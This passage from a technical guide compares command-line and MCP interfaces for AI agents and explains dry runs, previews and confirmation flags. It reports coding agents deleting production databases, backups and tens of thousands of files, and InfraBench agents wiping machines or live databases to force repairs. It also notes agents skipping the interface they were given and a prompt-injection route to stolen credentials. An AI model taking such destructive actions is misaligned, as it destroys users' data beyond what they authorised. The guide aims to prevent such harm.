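After an invalid action, the model saw an error message and got one chance to correct itself. On WebShop, the software accepted 77% of Qwen3-4B's corrections with structured calls and 50% with commands. The model eventually completed the task in 34% of these cases with structured calls and 18% with commands. Quoting caused some of the trouble with commands. In one run, the agent left a quotation mark unclosed, corrected it on the next attempt, and then ran out of steps before buying the shirt it was looking for. With structured calls, the agent completed the same task.

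The "command line" in this study is much narrower than a real one. On each turn, the software supplies a list of commands and the agent writes exactly one. It has no shell, pipes, scripts or files, and no `--help`, because the prompt already describes every command. The `bench` program is also new, so the model can't know it from training and is familiar only with the general look of commands. The arguments about reach, composition and an empty prompt therefore don't apply. The study is good evidence that notation alone gives neither side a consistent advantage, but it shows little about what an agent gains from a shell.

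### Choosing the action before writing it

Shi and colleagues also propose a repair method called DART, short for Decoupled Action Realization and Targeted Repair. It separates the choice of an action from the way the agent writes it. After a failure that has changed nothing, it works as follows:

1. The software asks the model to choose an action again, in a neutral format that contains only the operation and its values.
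2. It checks that the action is currently possible, and then fixes that choice.
3. It asks the model to write exactly this action as a command or a structured call.
4. If the result doesn't match the fixed choice, the model gets one correction. It may change the quoting or layout but not the action.
5. If that fails too, the agent returns to its ordinary way of retrying.

In one WebShop run, the agent had to select a pillow size that contained apostrophes. The software dropped them when it parsed the agent's first two commands. The agent could only change the quoting, and its third command worked.

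Shi and colleagues tested DART with only one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Scores rose by 0.8 to 6.7 points with commands and by 4.4 to 9.0 points with structured calls. Token use per task fell by 4,300 to 27,100 with structured calls but rose in two of the three environments with commands.

It isn't clear that repairing the notation produced these gains. Only four interventions in the evaluation reached the correction in step 4. Gemini also made few mistakes. In the main WebShop runs with structured calls, 0.4% of its attempts failed, or three or four across 100 tasks. DART can also intervene when a valid action makes no progress, and it sometimes reminds the model of the task. Giving the model a second look may therefore have helped more than separating its choice of action from the notation.

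### Loading the catalogue on demand

The best-known objection to MCP is that the catalogue fills the prompt. This depends on the scaffolding, because the protocol doesn't require the scaffolding to send every description to the model. Three arrangements avoid it:

- With **tool search**, the model searches the catalogue and receives only the descriptions that match.
- A **gateway** offers one tool that describes a named operation and another that runs it.
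- **Code execution**, as in Kelly's code mode, also keeps intermediate results out of the conversation.

Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, estimate how many tokens a gateway saves. A GitHub server with 80 tools takes about 55,000 tokens to describe. The gateway's two tools take 170, and the descriptions of two operations add 1,400, for a total of 1,570. The estimate is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it leaves out the extra turns needed to look up operations. The saving is still likely to be large for a big catalogue.

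In the study by Alier Forment and colleagues, Hermes used a pair of gateway tools and included seven tool descriptions in each request. The other scaffoldings sent all 44 from GitHub's server, and Claude Code sent 74 in total with its own tools. Hermes' median completed MCP run used 70,836 tokens, about a third of the 216,986 for the others. The gateway may explain only part of this difference, because Hermes was also among the scaffoldings that used fewer tokens without MCP. The researchers treat the gateway as a possible cause that needs its own test, since no other scaffolding in the study used one.

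Mao and Pradhan tested a catalogue of 826 GitHub tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code used tool search by default. Across Sonnet and GPT-5.4, native MCP succeeded in every run and used a median of 76,101 tokens. Their best version of `benchctl`, which could also search, succeeded in 87.5% of runs and used a median of 79,375. The overall difference in tokens almost disappeared when both interfaces let the model look up operations. But GPT-5.4 used fewer tokens with `benchctl` (64,916) than with MCP (94,823).

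Scalekit expects a similar effect from its own gateway, which would pick two or three relevant tools and cut token use in its easiest task from 44,000 to about 3,000. It hasn't published a test of this.

On-demand catalogues work much like progressive discovery on a command line. Searching the catalogue is like listing subcommands, and fetching a schema is like opening a help page. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, describes two ways developers avoid sending large catalogues. They present tools either as programs in a file system or as functions for the model's code to call. In an interview the foundation published, an engineer argues that the two approaches are the same idea in different syntax, since bash is a programming language too.

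### The case for MCP

People who prefer MCP mostly accept that a shell is better for a developer working on their own computer. Scalekit recommends a shell for this case, along with a short document of tips. The argument for MCP concerns agents that act for other people, and it has four main parts.

The first is **typed arguments**. An MCP server can reject a value of the wrong type before acting on it, and can declare the structure of its results. Malik and colleagues contrast this with commands whose output varies between operating systems, so that a pipe written for one system may count the wrong lines on another. A CLI that prints JSON and rejects bad values offers some of the same protection, but each program's author has to build that in.

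The second is **separate credentials**. An MCP server can hold the password or access token for a service, so the model never sees it. An agent with an ordinary shell can often read the credentials stored on the computer, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page might cause it to send them elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Sean Lynch, who considers "isolating the auth flow outside of the agent's context window" the real advantage of MCP and suggests that the ideal MCP might do only that.

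Separate credentials don't require MCP, however. GitHub (2026) describes replacing MCP calls in its automated workflows with `gh` commands. The commands go through a proxy that relays them to GitHub's servers without exposing the access token to the agent. When GitHub knows in advance what the agent will need, such as the changes in a pull request, the workflow runs `gh` before the agent starts and saves the output to files.

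The third part is **permissions and audit**. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' GitHub projects and writes to their task trackers. Scalekit points out that each action involves three identities: the agent, the user who authorized it and the user's organization. If the assistant runs `gh` with a developer's personal login, it has that developer's permissions, whichever customer it is working for. MCP has a standard way for each user to grant limited access and revoke it later. The server can also record who authorized each call, what the agent asked for and what it got back, while a shell's history normally contains only the commands.

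This is a real difference in what comes built in, but a developer can add much of it to a CLI. Scalekit objects that doing so amounts to rebuilding MCP's authorization. An MCP server that uses a single shared login has the same problem as `gh`, and an operator still has to set up and keep the log.

The fourth is **users without a shell**. In *MCP is the everyone-else interface*, davidsj describes building Quarri, a data product for people whose employers block the terminal and don't let them install software. They can still paste the address of an MCP server into a chat program, and the server handles the login and installation. He says a CLI version would reach roughly none of his users, although he uses one himself for testing. Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, adds that in a large company one team can run the official servers while other teams build agents that use them, which gives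 the company one place to control access. MindStudio also recommends MCP when an agent must work with tools that its developers can't know in advance.

Malik and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, make the broadest version of this case. They rate MCP better on nine of 14 criteria and the command line better on three, with two ties. These ratings are judgments, and they favor MCP by assuming that the shell has unrestricted access to the computer and the MCP server is properly configured. A shell in an isolated container with a limited account would score better on several criteria, and a badly configured server would score worse.

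In one of their examples, an agent queries a customer database either with the `psql` command and an administrator's login or through an MCP tool with `readonly` set to true. The MCP version is clearly safer as described, but in both cases safety depends mostly on the credential's permissions. The same database could give `psql` a read-only account, and the MCP tool is safe only if its server refuses writes even if the model sets `readonly` to false.

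Malik and colleagues still recommend both interfaces, with commands for local files, builds and version control, and MCP for production data and outside services. Mao and Pradhan reach nearly the same division.

### Which interface do agents actually use?

An agent that has both interfaces may not use the one its operator expects. Before their main experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues ran a similar task 21 times on a public repository with GitHub's MCP server attached. Six runs used only the MCP tools, six used only the shell, six used both, and three called no tools. In four runs, the agent bypassed both interfaces and queried GitHub's web API directly. Telling the agent to use the available interface barely changed this.

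Removing the alternative worked better. In the main experiment, all 25 command-line runs with recorded calls stayed with the command line, but only 11 of the 17 recorded MCP runs used only MCP tools. Of the other six, three also used shell commands, one also used a built-in note-taking tool, and two never called an MCP tool.

If an agent ignores the catalogue and finishes the job in its shell, a careless benchmark will credit MCP with an efficient success. The researchers therefore recommend reporting, for every comparison, which calls the agent made and how many tool descriptions each request contained.

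*When MCP is present, it always wins* (Sandoval, 2026) found a strong preference for MCP on a different service, CircleCI, which runs automated tests on software. CircleCI had added a button that copies a prompt for the user's coding agent. The prompt tells the agent to run a new command, `circleci run get <id> --failure-report`, which collects everything needed to diagnose a failed test run. More people clicked the button than ran the command.

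Sandoval then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a failed run to diagnose under ten conditions, with 27 samples in each. The conditions varied which of the CLI, the MCP server and the web API were available, and whether Sandoval told the agent to use the CLI. When MCP was available, the agent nearly always used it, even when told to use the CLI. Without MCP, it preferred the web API.

When Sandoval asked for reasons, the agent said that the API returned structured data and didn't need an interactive login. The CLI also had a `--json` option and was already logged in, but the prompt didn't include either fact. Sandoval added both, along with some example commands. Without MCP, the share of sessions that used the CLI rose from 0% to 100%, though some also called the API. When MCP was available, the agent still preferred MCP.

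A model's explanation of its own choice may not give the real cause, but here the behavior changed when the missing facts were added. Sandoval suggests that MCP has an advantage because its tool descriptions are already in the prompt, while a CLI needs an explanation in prose. If so, agents might choose a catalogue less often when it loads on demand, but the experiment didn't test this. The agents in the GitHub experiment may have turned to the shell so much more often because models are familiar with `gh`, while CircleCI's command was new. The two experiments also used different models and scaffoldings, so this is only a guess.

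An operator who wants an agent to use a particular CLI should therefore say in the prompt that the CLI is installed and logged in, and include an example command. If the choice matters for security, an instruction isn't enough, and the operator should remove the other interface and its credentials.

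## What does a dry run show, and what can it miss?

A dry run is a mode in which a command reports what it would do without doing it. A good one lets an agent notice that a deletion covers too many files before any are gone. But programs use the same name for different checks. Some list every file the command would touch, and others only confirm that the account has permission.

### Six checks called a dry run

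| What it does | Example | What the agent gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the targets | `git clean -n`, `rsync --dry-run` | The files the command would delete or copy |
| Prints the steps | `make -n` | The shell commands it would run |
| Checks permission | `aws ec2 terminate-instances --dry-run` | Whether the account may do this |
| Checks on the user's computer | `kubectl apply --dry-run=client` | The request it would send |
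| Checks on the server | `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | The record the server would store, or an error |
| Computes a plan | `terraform plan -out=tfplan` | A list of changes, saved for later |

Prasad and colleagues give `-n` and `--dry-run` as the standard flags for describing the changes a command would make. `git clean`, in the first row, fits that description best. It deletes files that the version-control program Git isn't tracking, but with `-n` it instead prints "Would remove" and the name of each. `rsync` copies files between directories or machines, but its dry run lists them only if the user also asks for detailed output, for example with `-v`.

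`make` builds software from recipes, which are lists of shell commands in a project's makefile. Its dry-run flag, `-n`, prints those commands but not their effects. If a recipe runs `./publish.sh`, the output includes that line but not what the script does.

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. According to AWS's *terminate-instances*, a dry run of that command checks only the user's permissions. It always returns an error, which is `DryRunOperation` if the user has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. An agent that reads every error as a refusal will therefore misunderstand `DryRunOperation`.

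Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, and its command-line client, `kubectl`, has two dry-run modes. In client mode, `kubectl` prints the request without sending it. In server mode, Kubernetes processes the request as usual, including filling in default values and checking the result, but stores nothing. Server mode originally had its own flag, `--server-dry-run`. According to the feature's design document, *KEP-576* (2018), users had trouble finding that flag, so the developers made `client` and `server` two values of one flag.

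In Kubernetes, a server-side dry run needs the same permissions as the real change, so an operator can't use those permissions to let an agent preview a change but not make it.

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, manages cloud services from text files that describe what should exist. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform first reads the current state of the real services, then compares it with the files and proposes changes that would make the services match the files.

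Exit codes for dry runs also differ between programs. With `-detailed-exitcode`, `terraform plan` returns 0 if nothing would change, 1 for an error and 2 if there are changes to apply. `make -q`, which checks whether anything needs rebuilding, returns 1 if something does and 2 for an error. An agent that applied one program's codes to the other would mistake pending work for an error.

### A deletion from start to finish

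Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a project's build products, the files that a compiler generated. They are all in the directory `build/`, which Git has instructions to ignore. Git's manual says that `-x` makes `git clean` delete ignored files as well and suggests it for removing build products. The agent therefore settles on this command, where `-d` includes directories and `-f` is the flag that makes Git delete:

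```
git clean -f -d -x
```

It first runs the command with `-n` in place of `-f`:

```
$ git clean -n -d -x
Would remove .env
Would remove build/
Would remove interviews.csv
Would remove notes/
```

The user asked for only one of these. `.env` is a common name for a file of passwords and settings that developers keep out of Git. The other two are work that the user hasn't added to Git yet. The `-x` flag adds ignored files to the list of targets but leaves the untracked ones on it.

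The agent limits the command to one path and previews it again:

```
$ git clean -n -d -x build/
Would remove build/
```

Now the list matches the request, and the agent changes `-n` back to `-f`:

```
$ git clean -f -d -x build/
Removing build/
```

This took three turns instead of one. The original command would have deleted the passwords and the interviews, and Git could not have restored them because it never had a copy. The web developer Stefan Judis warns about this kind of loss and notes that people easily add `-f` out of habit.

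The last two commands differ by one letter, which makes the second preview trustworthy. If the agent had to write the real command in a different form, it could make a new mistake after checking.

### What a preview has to contain

The agent caught the mistake because Git printed the names. A count such as "Would remove 4 items" might have alerted an agent that expected one item, but it wouldn't have shown which ones to keep.

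Git's preview still leaves things out. It prints `build/` as one line, whatever the directory contains. If the user had saved a signed contract in there, both previews would have looked the same. A more informative preview of the first command might be:

```
Would permanently delete 4 items (1,312 files):
  .env               1 file     ignored
  build/         1,308 files    ignored
  interviews.csv     1 file     untracked
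  notes/             2 files    untracked
Git has no copy of these files and can't restore them.
Nothing has been deleted yet.
```

The count of affected items belongs in the first line of a dry run's output because the scaffolding may cut off a long list. The count is most useful when the list is too long to read. An agent that expects to archive about 20 messages and sees 4,000 can stop right there. But if the command selects the wrong items and their number matches what the agent expected, the count won't show the mistake, so the output still needs to list the names.

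If the agent still has doubts after a dry run, its next step should depend on whether the user can undo the change. It can reasonably go ahead if the files will go to a trash folder, but it should ask if they will be permanently deleted. Information about undoing a change is often on the help page but not in the preview. For example, AWS warns in its documentation that terminating an instance is permanent, but the dry-run replies it documents concern only permission.

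A preview of a change to existing data should show the old value next to the new one. If it shows only "Would set the price to 40", the agent may not realize that the current price is 4,000 and that the new one is probably wrong.

### Where previews fall short

The first problem is that a preview can go out of date. Someone may save a file in `build/` a second after the agent runs it. HashiCorp warns that other changes can alter what a plan does, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. An agent usually acts within seconds, but a plan that needs a colleague's approval can wait for days.

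Many previews also check less than their name suggests. Kubernetes lets operators define their own record types, called custom resources. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that only the server validates their names, so a local dry run can't catch a mistake there. The Google Workspace CLI's `--dry-run` has the same limitation. Poehnelt recommends it for operations that change data, where an invented parameter could destroy something, but it checks the request without contacting Google. It can therefore catch a malformed request, but not a well-formed document ID that belongs to the wrong document.

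The gap between what a dry run reports and what it checks is widest for EC2. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* describes `DryRunOperation` as meaning that the request "would have succeeded", but a permission check can't establish that. In one AWS example, a request to terminate four instances, two in each of two availability zones, includes one instance with termination protection. The request reports failure, but the two instances in the other zone are terminated, while the protected instance and the one in its zone keep running. The documentation doesn't indicate that a dry run would reveal this.

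An agent that calls the Kubernetes API with `curl` instead of `kubectl` can make a change it meant only to preview. Adding `?dryRun=All` to the request produces a dry run, but adding `?dryRun` without a value makes the real change, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

Even a thorough preview usually stops at the first effect. A Kubernetes dry run ends before the server stores the record, and much of what Kubernetes does happens after that. If an agent changes the number of running copies of a program from ten to one, the dry run returns a record containing the number 1. Kubernetes would stop the other nine copies only after storing that record, so the preview doesn't list them. Prasad and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing a number in a configuration file implicitly deletes nine things, and say developers should treat it as a severe risk. Terminating an EC2 instance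 also deletes the disks attached at launch, unless someone has changed the default.

Some values don't exist until the real run. Kubernetes may generate a different name, identifier or network address each time, so an agent shouldn't copy one from a dry run into its next command. Similarly, when Terraform can't read some data until it applies the plan, it marks everything that depends on that data as a possible change. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a case in which the plan listed two changes but Terraform made only one, because the data hadn't changed. Listing an extra change is safer than missing one, but an agent that compared the two numbers might conclude that something had failed.

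### Dry runs that run something

A few dry runs execute part of the job. GNU's manual for `make` says that `-n` has no effect on recipe lines that begin with `+` or contain `$(MAKE)`. Take this recipe:

```
clean:
	+rm -rf build
```

Here `make -n clean` deletes the directory. `make` runs lines containing `$(MAKE)` even in a dry run because large projects often have one makefile that starts `make` again for each part, and the outer program has to start the inner one to find out what it would do. But `make` runs the whole line, so if the line also contains an ordinary delete command, that runs too. `make -n` also runs any recipes needed to update makefiles that the main one includes.

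While previewing changes with a plan, Terraform can run a program to look up a value if the configuration contains an external data source. HashiCorp's *External Data Source* says Terraform expects the program to have no observable side effects and runs it whenever Terraform refreshes its information. By default, that happens before every plan. One user posted a question on HashiCorp's forum, *Terraform data external resource bash script executing while run terraform plan*, after a script had run during both the plan and the real run. If such a script registers a new server or sends a message, it will do so during the preview too.

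Kubernetes operators can connect their own programs, called admission webhooks, to check or modify each request. If a webhook might have side effects and doesn't support dry runs, Kubernetes rejects the dry run. The agent gets an error even though the real request might have worked, but nothing has changed. This protection relies on each webhook's author to declare side effects correctly.

An agent should therefore look at an unfamiliar makefile or Terraform configuration before previewing it, especially if it came from a stranger. The agent can search a makefile for lines with `+` or `$(MAKE)` in one command, and can search a Terraform configuration for `data "external"`.

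### Tying the action to the preview

A saved plan reduces the risk that the action differs from the preview. With Terraform, it takes three commands:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

The first command saves the plan to a file, the second displays it, and the third carries it out. HashiCorp says the third makes only the changes listed in the plan.

Terraform also checks whether the plan is out of date. It keeps a record of everything it manages, and each saved version of that record has a lineage and a serial. According to an answer in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the lineage identifies the series of records and stays the same, while the serial is a number that rises with each new version. The plan file contains both values from the record it was based on. If either one no longer matches when someone applies the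 plan, Terraform stops with an error.

In another thread, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user got a stale plan error after waiting a couple of days and wanted to know what had changed. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, so the reply suggested printing the old plan and a new one as text and comparing those. An agent can do this in a single turn.

The check can miss changes made outside Terraform, because the serial counts versions of Terraform's own record. If someone changes a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial doesn't rise until Terraform next updates its record, so the plan can pass the check even though the server has changed.

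An agent can also easily preview one plan and apply another. If it runs `terraform plan`, reads the result and then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, Terraform computes a second plan and carries it out without giving the agent a chance to review it. The two plans are usually the same, but they can differ. The agent should save the first plan to a file and apply that file.

Terraform doesn't show a confirmation prompt when it applies a saved plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the file as the approval, even if the plan deletes resources. If a person is supposed to approve the plan, the operator has to arrange that between creating the plan and applying it. The plan file also contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable form, including ones Terraform hides on the screen, so an agent should read the plan with `terraform show` and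 not open or share the file itself.

Kubernetes offers similar protection, but only for single records. Each record has a `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the record does. The agent reads the record and sends that version back with its change. If someone else has modified the record in the meantime, the server rejects the change with `409 Conflict`. For requests that patch part of a record, this check is optional and runs only if the agent includes the version.

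The files that match a pattern can change between the dry run and the real run. An agent can guard against this by replacing the pattern with the exact names from the preview. If `*.log` matched three files, deleting those three by name leaves alone a fourth that appears later. A developer could also add a flag such as `--expect 3`, which would make the command stop if the number of targets had changed.

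### Should the preview be the default?

The designs differ most in what happens when the agent leaves out a flag:

| Design | Example | Without the flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preview on request | `kubectl apply`, with `--dry-run=server` to preview | The change happens |
| Preview by default | A program that acts only with `--apply` | The program prints a preview |
| The user must choose | `git clean`, with `-n` or `-f` | An error |
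| Confirmation prompt | `terraform apply`, with `-auto-approve` to skip the prompt | The program shows the plan and waits |

The most common design shows a preview only when the agent requests it with a flag such as `--dry-run`. This suits commands that are usually harmless, but it works only if the agent knows about the flag and remembers to use it. Poehnelt's skill files for the Google Workspace CLI include an instruction to use `--dry-run` before every change.

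When a command previews by default, forgetting the flag wastes a turn instead of deleting a file. Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano (2024), would personally prefer this for `git clean`, which by default gives an error when run without `-f`. In a mailing-list discussion titled *what should "git clean -n -f [-d] [-x] &lt;pattern&gt;" do?*, he wrote that the error irritates him and that the command should instead list the files it would delete, perhaps with a note about `-f`. He treated this as separate from the thread's main question, and Git still gives the error.

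This design has two weaknesses. First, an agent may mistake the preview for the actual deletion, especially since a successful preview normally returns exit code zero. The output should therefore end with something like "Nothing has been deleted. Add --apply to delete these files." Second, if every useful call needs `--apply`, an agent that has learned the command may include the flag on the first call and skip the preview. People bypass safeguards too. Jeff King, another Git developer, said in the same thread that he had turned off the requirement for `-f` because he found it "a pointless roadblock".

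A confirmation prompt works well for a person, who sees the plan and decides immediately, but with an agent it can cause a hang or a silent failure, as with the prompts that Yang and colleagues tested. Terraform avoids both when run with `-input=false`, which disables the approval prompt and makes it stop as if the answer were no.

Prasad and colleagues suggest matching the confirmation to the danger:

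- **Mild**, such as deleting one file: a prompt is optional.
- **Moderate**, such as deleting a directory or something on a remote server: prompt, and consider offering a dry run.
- **Severe**, such as deleting a whole application: make the user type its name, or pass it in a flag like `--confirm="name-of-thing"`.

Having to type the application's name to confirm a command keeps a person from pressing "y" without thinking. It probably protects an agent less, because an agent that has chosen the wrong application will copy the wrong name into both the command and the confirmation. It still stops an agent from confirming everything with the same flag out of habit.

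Commands that agents use should probably preview by default when they delete or send things in bulk, and only on request otherwise. A developer can't easily make an existing command preview by default, because scripts that rely on it would stop working without reporting an error.

### Why `--yes` and `--force` should differ

An agent that can't answer prompts needs a flag to skip them. Many programs use `--force` for this, which Prasad and colleagues list as a normal use of the flag. But they also list a second use, going ahead despite a problem, as when `rm -f` deletes a file that appears to be protected.

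It is safer to have two separate flags. `--yes` should skip the confirmation question, but the program should still stop if it finds a problem. `--force` should make the program continue despite the problem. Suppose the `hothouse` program from earlier asked for confirmation before every watering, and `--force` was the only way to skip the question. The agent would add `--force` to every command. It would then never see the message that bed B4 was watered two minutes ago, because the same flag turns off that check.

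`--force` has other meanings too. In `aws ec2 terminate-instances`, it lets AWS shut down a machine that doesn't stop in time, without first writing its unsaved data to disk. An agent that adds the flag only to avoid a prompt risks losing data.

In `git clean`, repeating the `-f` flag changes what the command deletes. One `-f` means "delete", and a second means "also delete other Git repositories inside this one", which could destroy a separate project. Hamano added the second meaning in 2009 and now calls it a mistake. He argues that risks don't form a single scale. If Git later required a third `-f` to delete some other kind of file, nobody could delete those files without also allowing the deletion of nested repositories. He would prefer a flag that names the risk, such as `--nested-repo`. A specific flag is also easier for an operator to forbid or to find in a log.

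The thread began with the question of what `-n` and `-f` should do together. At the time, Git gave priority to `-n` and deleted nothing. Hamano considered the usual rule that the last flag wins, under which `git clean -n -f` would delete files, but thought the change too dangerous for existing users. Other developers expected a dry run to show what the rest of the command would do, including any `-f`. This rule is the most useful for an agent, because the agent can then add `--dry-run` to any command and know that it's safe.

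### Is the extra turn worth it?

A preview usually costs very little. The twelve-turn job from the section on costs uses the equivalent of 23,700 full-price input tokens, assuming cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. One more turn of average size adds 2,180, or about 9%, and takes a few seconds.

Suppose a preview costs one cent and a wrong deletion wastes an hour of someone's work, worth $50. The preview then pays for itself if it prevents more than one such mistake in 5,000 uses. That rate is low, but the preview can prevent a mistake only if it shows the mistake and the agent notices it. AWS's permission check doesn't show when the agent has chosen the wrong machine, because it gives the same answer as for the right one. Agents can also miss a mistake that is shown to them. In the study by Wu and colleagues, agents often read a faulty file back and still reported success.

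The agent also has to see the preview before it acts. This command doesn't allow that:

```
git clean -n -d -x && git clean -f -d -x
```

The shell prints the list and then deletes everything on it, in a single turn. The deletion needs its own turn.

A preview is most valuable when the command uses a pattern or a search to choose its targets, when it affects many things at once, or when nobody can undo it. It's often not worth a turn in these cases:

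- The command only reads.
- The agent can easily reverse the change, such as a new target temperature in `hothouse`.
- The command names one exact target that the agent has just looked at.
- The preview checks only something the agent already knows, such as its permissions.

For changes that are easy to reverse, reading back the result is usually a better use of a turn than a dry run, because it shows what happened instead of a prediction. For a long series of similar changes, the agent can preview the first one, carry it out and check the result before running the rest as a batch. If the batch command determines which targets to change, the agent needs to preview the batch too.

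## What protects the user when there is no preview or the agent skips it?

The most dependable protections are an account that can't delete anything important and a backup the agent can't reach, because neither depends on the agent being careful. Scaffolding can also keep old versions of files so the user can undo a mistake. None of this helps once an email or payment has been sent, so in those cases the check has to come before the command.

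### How careful are agents on their own?

Newer models take fewer destructive actions in their developers' tests. In one test, described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an agent has to finish a task on a simulated production system with little time and no way to ask for guidance. The task is hard to complete without side effects. Mythos Preview did something destructive in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. These two failures together came to 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card.

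A second test gave much higher numbers. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that point and had both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. According to the summary, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18% to 25% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. Anthropic picked these sessions because something had gone wrong in them, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. But they suggest that a nearly perfect score in a simulation doesn't carry over to the hardest moments of real work. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively while pursuing a user's goal.

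OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Scores for avoiding destructive actions, quoted by OwnYourAI, rose from 0.66 to 0.88 over five versions of OpenAI's Codex models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorized transactions.

Independent evidence is less encouraging, though it comes from weaker models. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and phrased each one in 32 ways. Some versions named the exact target, while others used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several. Some placed the work on a contained system, and others on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread. The agents ran without any confirmation prompts. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted on each kind of system, and what it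 did in some of the others:

| Scaffolding and model | Acted, contained | Acted, shared | Asked a question | Stopped with a plan, analysis or dry run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 46.1% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 60.0% | 55.0% | 10.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
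| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 47.4% | 48.8% | 31.8% | 18.6% |

The agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would have been worse. The clarity of the instruction affected the outcome far more. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest wording, that fell to 8.6%, because the agent usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. Ji and colleagues therefore advise users to name the exact resource.

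### Do agents use dry runs without being told?

No one seems to have published a measurement of this. The last column of the table comes closest, but it combines dry runs with plans, analyses and other stops. It also leaves out agents that previewed a change and then made it, which is how an agent should normally use a dry run.

A direct experiment would not be difficult. The researchers would need a few dozen deletion tasks, some with a familiar command such as `git clean` and some with an invented one. In half of the tasks, the obvious command would delete something the user wanted to keep, and the preview would show it. Each agent would work under one of four conditions:

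- Only the help page mentions `--dry-run`.
- The user's request includes an instruction to preview before deleting.
- The command refuses to run the first time and suggests `--dry-run` in its error message.
- The command previews by default and needs `--apply` to delete anything.

A program would record whether the agent previewed, whether it changed the command afterwards, and which files were left at the end. It would count these separately because an agent can run a preview and ignore it. The harmless tasks would show how many turns previewing adds when nothing is wrong. About 80 independent runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise in previewing from 20% to 40%. An easier first step would be to search existing logs, such as the sessions in *SWE-chat*, and count how often `git clean -n` comes before `git clean -f`.

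### Three incidents

**A misplaced quotation mark.** In July 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor tried to delete one temporary folder on a Windows computer. The user gives the exact command in *Agent Shell*, a report on Cursor's forum:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

`cmd` is the older Windows shell, and `rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. In many programs, `\"` puts a quotation mark inside quoted text, but `cmd` doesn't reliably do this. Gizmochina (2026), describing a similar loss involving a script from OpenAI's Codex, explains that the path shrinks to a single `\`, which Windows interprets as the top of the current drive. In the Cursor case, Windows recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds.

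Six weeks earlier, another Cursor user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows, according to *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. Cursor's staff replied that they already knew about the problem. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user describes what may be the same fault.

An ordinary preview might not have helped. `rmdir` has no dry-run mode, and if the agent had listed the folder with a correctly quoted command, it would have seen the right files and then deleted the wrong ones. Only a listing that went through the same faulty quoting could have exposed the mistake. Read-back would have come too late to save the files. An account that could change only the project's folders would have limited the damage to those folders.

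In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The original Reddit post is gone, so the account is hard to check. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere. The agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't recover the file history.

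A preview that followed the links and printed a total would have helped here, because 48,000 files is a lot for a test environment. A preview that printed only the top folder would have looked fine. Making the live files read-only for this job would have prevented the loss, and a copy of the repository on another machine would have preserved everything the developer had uploaded.

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental companies, was working on a staging system, a copy used for testing. Ji and colleagues report that it deleted the production database and its backups instead. Baba Aissa (2026) writes in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. A preview might have prevented this if it had displayed the word "production" and the agent had heeded it. A credential that worked only on staging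 would have prevented it even without a preview. Reading back the system's state after the command could only have confirmed the loss.

In a similar incident in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data. Ji and colleagues also list earlier cases involving Replit and Gemini CLI, from July 2025.

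In all these cases the agent affected something it hadn't meant to. An agent can also destroy the target it intended, but for a bad reason. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair servers, reviewers found agents deleting a live copy of a database and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group. A list of targets would not have helped, because the agents already knew what they were deleting.

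### Running the command on a temporary layer

An overlay file system lets a command run for real without touching the real files. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, consider using one in a shell where the user types requests in plain language and a model writes the code. With the `git clean` command from the dry-run example, it would work like this:

1. The shell places an empty layer over the file system. The command sees ordinary files and doesn't need to know about the layer.
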